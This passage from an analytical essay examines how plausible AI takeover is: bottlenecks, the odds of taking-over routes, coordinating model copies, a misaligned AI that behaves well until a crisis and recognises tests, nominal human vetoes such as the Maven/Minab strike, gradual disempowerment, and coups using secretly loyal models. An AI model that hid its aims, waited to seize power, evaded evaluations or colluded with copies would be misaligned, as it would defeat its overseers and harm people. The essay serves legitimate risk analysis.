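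At the start of the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis. Real AI had reached that point by November 2026, since the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic released also covers the original hypothesis. People in the real world were already paying more attention than those in the book. Government institutes test new models for their ability to hack, and banks block agents they do not recognise. These defences make the story less plausible as written. But proving theorems is only one of Sable's abilities, and as far as anyone knows, the defences have not yet faced an AI trying to seize power.

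No present test can settle whether a far more capable AI could get past future defenders, because those defenders will also have better AI than today's. Tests can measure how often today's monitors catch today's systems.

### Things that resources may not buy

Some things a takeover might require take time, however much money the AI has. In the Sable story, the AI invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Critics reply that new technology needs precise manufacturing, special materials and many rounds of testing. Even an AI indifferent to safety would want to test a new pathogen, because a failed first attack would alert everyone. The critics also doubt that more thinking speeds up science much, because the number of researchers has grown enormously since the 1950s without an obvious increase in the rate of progress.

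Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, rely on simulations, and design technology with enough margin for error to work despite what it didn't know. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Another reply is that many technologies might give an AI a decisive advantage, and it would need only one where reasoning could replace most of the testing. Kraus accepts that these methods could bring very large speed-ups but thinks that self-replicating factories might still be hard to build, especially for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. Nobody can test these claims before such an AI exists. An AI system's success at predicting protein shapes shows that reasoning can sometimes replace years of laboratory work, but the system learned from measurements people had spent decades collecting.

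Chaos, one of the limits on Amodei's list, may also restrict an AI's foresight, because it makes small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Real weather is even harder to predict because the smallest errors grow fastest, and many meteorologists put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Nobody has shown that politics is chaotic in this strict sense, but accidents clearly affect it. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near one of the assassins, who killed the Archduke, and the killing led to the First World War.

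If politics is similarly unpredictable, an AI could not plan a takeover years ahead in detail. But it might not need to, because it could keep several plans open and adjust as events unfolded. Chess engines win without predicting every move their opponents make, and generals have won wars without foreseeing each battle. However, the AI would then have to wait to see the results of its actions, which would give people more time to notice. Carlsmith warns against being too quick to rule out what such systems could do, but also against assuming that they could make every kind of prediction that is physically possible.

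For now, an AI also needs people to keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants that supply the grid, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. An AI that understood this might keep people alive and working until robots could maintain the grid and build more robots.

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND asked what it would take for an AI to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer describes how they examined three threats:

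| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | probably not, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | people are too numerous and spread out |
| Engineered diseases | plausibly, with a combination of pathogens | isolated communities would survive at first |
| Heating the planet | yes, with a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases | making the gases without anyone stopping it |

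Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, got people to help while it hid its actions, and kept going without human support. The researchers had expected to find no scenario that could cause extinction. They ended up thinking it would be very hard but not impossible.

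This is a weaker objection to takeover than to extinction. An AI could have decisive power while many people were still alive, as conquerors usually do. A comment beneath *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that once people had lost control, an AI that wanted them dead would not need to kill them quickly. That seems right, but it applies only after the AI has taken control. Most takeovers would still have to meet two of the four requirements, physical control and hidden human help.

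### One route or every step

Bottlenecks affect economic growth and takeover differently. An economy can grow much faster only if every essential input grows, but an AI seeking power can choose among several routes, such as stealing money, threatening officials, hijacking machines or releasing a disease, and may need only one to work.

Suppose there are five independent routes, and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

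1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

Now suppose that a project has five required steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all five work is

0.5⁵ = 3.1%

So several unlikely routes can be more dangerous than they look, while a chain of fairly likely steps can easily fail.

These numbers are illustrative, and they unrealistically assume that the routes are independent. All five might fail for the same reason, perhaps because monitoring is good everywhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that defences are poor. If they are, each route independently has a 50% chance of success; otherwise, none can work. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 9.7%.

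Shared causes have the opposite effect on required steps. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be very capable, with a 90% chance at each step, or much less capable, with a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed rises to 29.5%.

| | Independent | Partly shared causes | Fully shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five routes works (5% each) | 22.6% | 9.7% | 5% |
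| All five steps work (50% each) | 3.1% | 29.5% | 50% |

A real takeover would involve several routes, each with its own steps. Stealing money, for example, helps only if the AI can hide it, spend it and keep the people it pays from being arrested. Suppose there are five routes, each with five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of success. If all the steps are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 14.7%. If instead the AI is equally likely to be very capable or much less capable, as before, the chance is 49.4%.

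This may explain part of the disagreement between the two sides. Critics tend to describe independent obstacles, any one of which could stop the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write as if nearly everything depends on the AI's capability, so that a capable enough AI would overcome all the obstacles. The two sides can agree about how hard each step looks and still reach very different estimates of the AI's overall chance of success. The truth is probably in between, because greater capability would help with hacking, persuasion and planning all at once but would do much less to speed up a chip factory or a clinical trial.

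An AI that fails without being noticed can try another route, but a public failure may lead people to close the other routes, as airlines did when they locked cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001.

### Many copies acting together

Copies of one model could coordinate better than most human groups because they start with the same knowledge and aims and can exchange information quickly. Karnofsky argues that this undermines the hope that competing AI systems would keep each other in check. If the systems all sided with one another against people, spreading their ownership across many companies would make little difference.

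Having many copies also creates risks for the AI. Suppose 100,000 copies take part in a conspiracy, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of giving it away. The chance that none does so for a month is about 5%. Copies also share weaknesses, so a method that exposes one may expose the rest. The hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's example rely on a developer's data centres, whereas an escaped model would have to rent or steal the computers it needs.

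An AI might also hesitate to build helpers that are not exact copies. Gans assumes that an AI can gain power only by creating a specialist whose goal is to accumulate power. The specialist would take the first AI's resources too, so an AI that understood this would refuse to create it. The problem would disappear if an AI could pass on its own goal exactly, but AI developers have not yet found a reliable way to do that themselves.

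AI systems might also oppose one another. Kraus expects billions of competent agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and thinks many might help stop it even if they were imperfectly aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. The disagreement depends on how well people can align systems that do not exist yet, so present evidence cannot settle it.

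### An AI that waits

An AI doesn't have to act faster than people can respond if they see no reason to stop it. Karnofsky compares such an AI to a population that doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of winning. Carlsmith likewise suggests that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, until something such as a crisis changed its chances of success. Meanwhile, people would be building robots and connecting AI to more bank accounts and factories, which would ease several bottlenecks without any effort from the AI.

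Waiting has risks, however. Even the popular GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT. If a model had a 50% chance of being replaced each year, it would have about a 3% chance of lasting five years. It could rely on its successors to act only if they shared its goals, and developers might train those goals out without knowing they existed. Defences may also improve while it waits.

The risk from a patient AI is hard to judge because it would behave just like a trustworthy one until it had a chance to seize power. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weaker evidence of trustworthiness than they seemed. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by staging what looks like a real opportunity to seize power, but a capable enough model might recognise the test.

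## Power that people hand over

A patient AI would depend on people continuing to give it access and resources. They already do this, mostly because it saves them time or money.

The bottlenecks constrain an AI least when an established operator lets it make decisions. A ministry that lets an AI award its contracts, for example, already has a budget, staff, a legal right to sign and citizens who accept its decisions, so the AI does not have to earn money, pass an identity check or persuade anyone to obey it. Checking the results still takes time, but the ministry can skip the checks. The operator keeps more power if people review the decisions closely and could still make them without the AI.

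### When a veto stops working

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. If the model only *advises*, nothing happens until a loan officer decides. If it *decides subject to veto*, its decision takes effect unless the officer stops it. If it *decides without review*, the applicant gets the answer at once, and the officer may see only monthly totals.

A veto can become a formality that rarely changes anything. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program had picked out the requests. Cigna disputed the report, but if the figures are right, the program made the decisions that the doctors signed.

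The arithmetic is similar in any busy office. An officer who has to approve 960 decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48, or 5%. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, there are about 19 errors that day, and she can expect to find one.

More time doesn't help an officer who sees only the model's own summary of the case. She may also have to justify her decision whenever she disagrees with the model, but not when she agrees. The European Union's highest court recognised this problem in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

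A low rate of human override is therefore hard to interpret. If reviewers never overrule a correct decision,

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

If reviewers override 1% of an AI's decisions, the AI could be wrong 1% of the time and the reviewers catch every error, or it could be wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in ten. An operator can find out which by planting errors, much as airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

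### What the figures cover

Some of the best figures come from programming. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of the actions it asked permission for. The company then introduced a mode in which another AI model screens the actions, so a person no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This works better in programming, where people can undo many mistakes, than in decisions such as firing employees or ordering air strikes.

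From 2014, Poland's government used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The constitutional court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abandoned it in 2019.

No national statistics office is known to publish the share of business or government decisions that AI makes, or how often people overrule it. Surveys usually ask whether a company uses AI, so a company that drafts emails with it may count the same as one that lets it set every price. American federal agencies list their uses of AI, but one entry may cover ten decisions or ten million. For military decisions, there are no good public figures.

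### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that officers can plan strikes in one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and language models such as Claude summarise documents for it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

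Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Spending an hour checking each target would take about 125 people, each working one eight-hour shift. The American military has far more analysts than that, and it had chosen many of the targets long before the war, so the pace does not prove that nobody checked them.

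On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182, according to KEYT. Most accounts agree that at least 120 of the dead were children. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. Officials later said they would withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Newsweek found that they were still unpublished on 26 November.

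The published accounts largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. The military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard base. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images and overlooked public information showing that the site was a school. They think an AI comparing the images, or a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, blames faulty databases and a missed note that identified the school.

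Later reports gave more weight to haste. Three CNN sources said the targeting platform itself contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had also listed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. The headline of Erfan's summary of that report, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes too far, since AI was only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

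These accounts are compatible. Maven may have recommended a site from an old list that people had compiled, and officers who trusted the system may have skipped the check. In that case, the error would have been human, and the AI would have helped it lead to a strike sooner. This is plausible but unproven, because the public evidence does not show whether anybody examined the recommendation, for how long, or whether officers without Maven would have noticed the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that humans make such decisions, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Even if a person approved the strike, the approval may have been nominal.

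Evidence about Maven's general performance doesn't settle the question either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition, whereas the problem in Minab was an outdated record. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and that harm increased. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not explain the increase.

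The American command responsible for the region has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automatic comparison with public maps might well have caught this error, but it would also leave reviewers relying on AI to flag doubtful targets.

### Gradual disempowerment

An officer who approves a strike can at least be ordered to look more carefully next time. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which appeared at a machine-learning conference under the title *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that a long series of sensible-looking decisions to delegate could end with people unable to reclaim control. The argument has five steps:

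1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed as workers, officials and soldiers.
3. AI that can do this work makes people less necessary.
4. Companies and states that delegate more outcompete those that delegate less, so leaders feel pressure to continue even if they see the danger.
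5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Whoever holds economic power influences culture and politics, for example, and these influence the economy in turn. Eventually people cannot reverse the process.

A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and to take a general strike seriously. If it lived on taxes from automated factories, it would lose little revenue in a strike. Citizens could still vote, but a government that no longer needed them would find it easier to ignore the result, even if no AI wanted power.

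The second step is hard to test, because no large society has ever managed without human labour. The fourth depends on how much delegation helps. Suppose two equally large companies grow by 3% a year under human management, and one then hands its decisions to AI. If this raises its growth to 5%, the other company still has 41% of their combined business after 20 years. If it raises growth to 20%, the other company has less than 5%. People could resist the pressure to delegate for a long time in the first case, but probably not in the second.

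### Taking authority back

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the companies. Even if nobody earned a wage, the profits would go to human shareholders, who could have AI invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. Davidson also doubts that the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power, since honest AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that if people solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

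This reply relies heavily on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain's tax office works in the king's name, but he has no say over the money. But English kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution, so their history is little evidence that rulers give up power without noticing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose power include feedback that worsens the loss but leave out feedback that would slow it. People organise, strike, sue and vote, sometimes before a technology has had the effects they expect. This resistance makes a steady loss of power less likely, but it may not succeed, and Jedlička expects major conflict.

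Voters and courts have taken decisions back from machines, as with Poland's program for the unemployed and Britain's exam grades. In both cases, clerks and teachers still knew how to do the work. An agency that had dismissed its specialists 20 years earlier might have to close if a court ordered it to stop using the machine. Taking decisions back therefore depends on keeping people who can make them, even while they look like an unnecessary expense.

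Davidson also expects people to deal with these problems better once they appear, with AI's help. That is reasonable for problems that develop slowly and visibly, but people may depend more on AI by the time they appear. He adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if it is well aligned, because human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it is good depends on whose interests the AI serves and whether people could tell if it stopped serving them.

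### Power for a few people

Even if some people keep control, most may not. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI to oil. Rulers who live on oil money need productive citizens less and often neglect them, and AI could have the same effect everywhere. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then replace workers layer by layer until only the top executives remain, and perhaps replace them too. They acknowledge that regulation, unions, cost and cautious managers could slow this. They propose protecting society against AI catastrophes without centralising control, spreading AI widely (preferably in forms that make people more productive), and strengthening democratic institutions.

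Oil wealth doesn't always lead a state to neglect its citizens. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and still looks after its people, probably because its democracy was already strong. Political scientists also disagree about how far oil causes bad government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for it to do so. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work. But pensioners live among voters and taxpayers whom the state still needs, and Norway still needs its workers, so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

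Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar outcome as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but extreme. In this scenario, governments that want growth and military strength exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They can punish a whole country by cutting off its AI. People learn fewer skills because they cannot compete with machines, which makes them even easier to replace. The rich no longer depend on everyone else and stop supporting public education or a basic income. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, and he notes that such concentration would be less likely if rivals could catch up cheaply. However, rich and poor could stop depending on each other even without a monopoly, so competition policy alone would not prevent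 this.

A small group could also take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the special forces they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could also make a plot easier to hide. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, it has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 95%.

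Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to one person, and those models might pass the loyalty on to their successors. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties, and making sure no small group alone controls the most capable systems.

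An AI that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than soldiers, whom plotters can bribe or frighten. But soldiers each decide for themselves whether to obey, whereas copies of one model would probably all make the same decision. Plotters who relied on AI would also have to trust it not to keep the power it won for them.

For now, a coup would need many people to occupy buildings and patrol streets, because no country has anything like the robot army Arendt imagined. A leader in control of an existing government would avoid part of this difficulty, since they could buy the robots openly with public money and give them to units that already have the right to use force.
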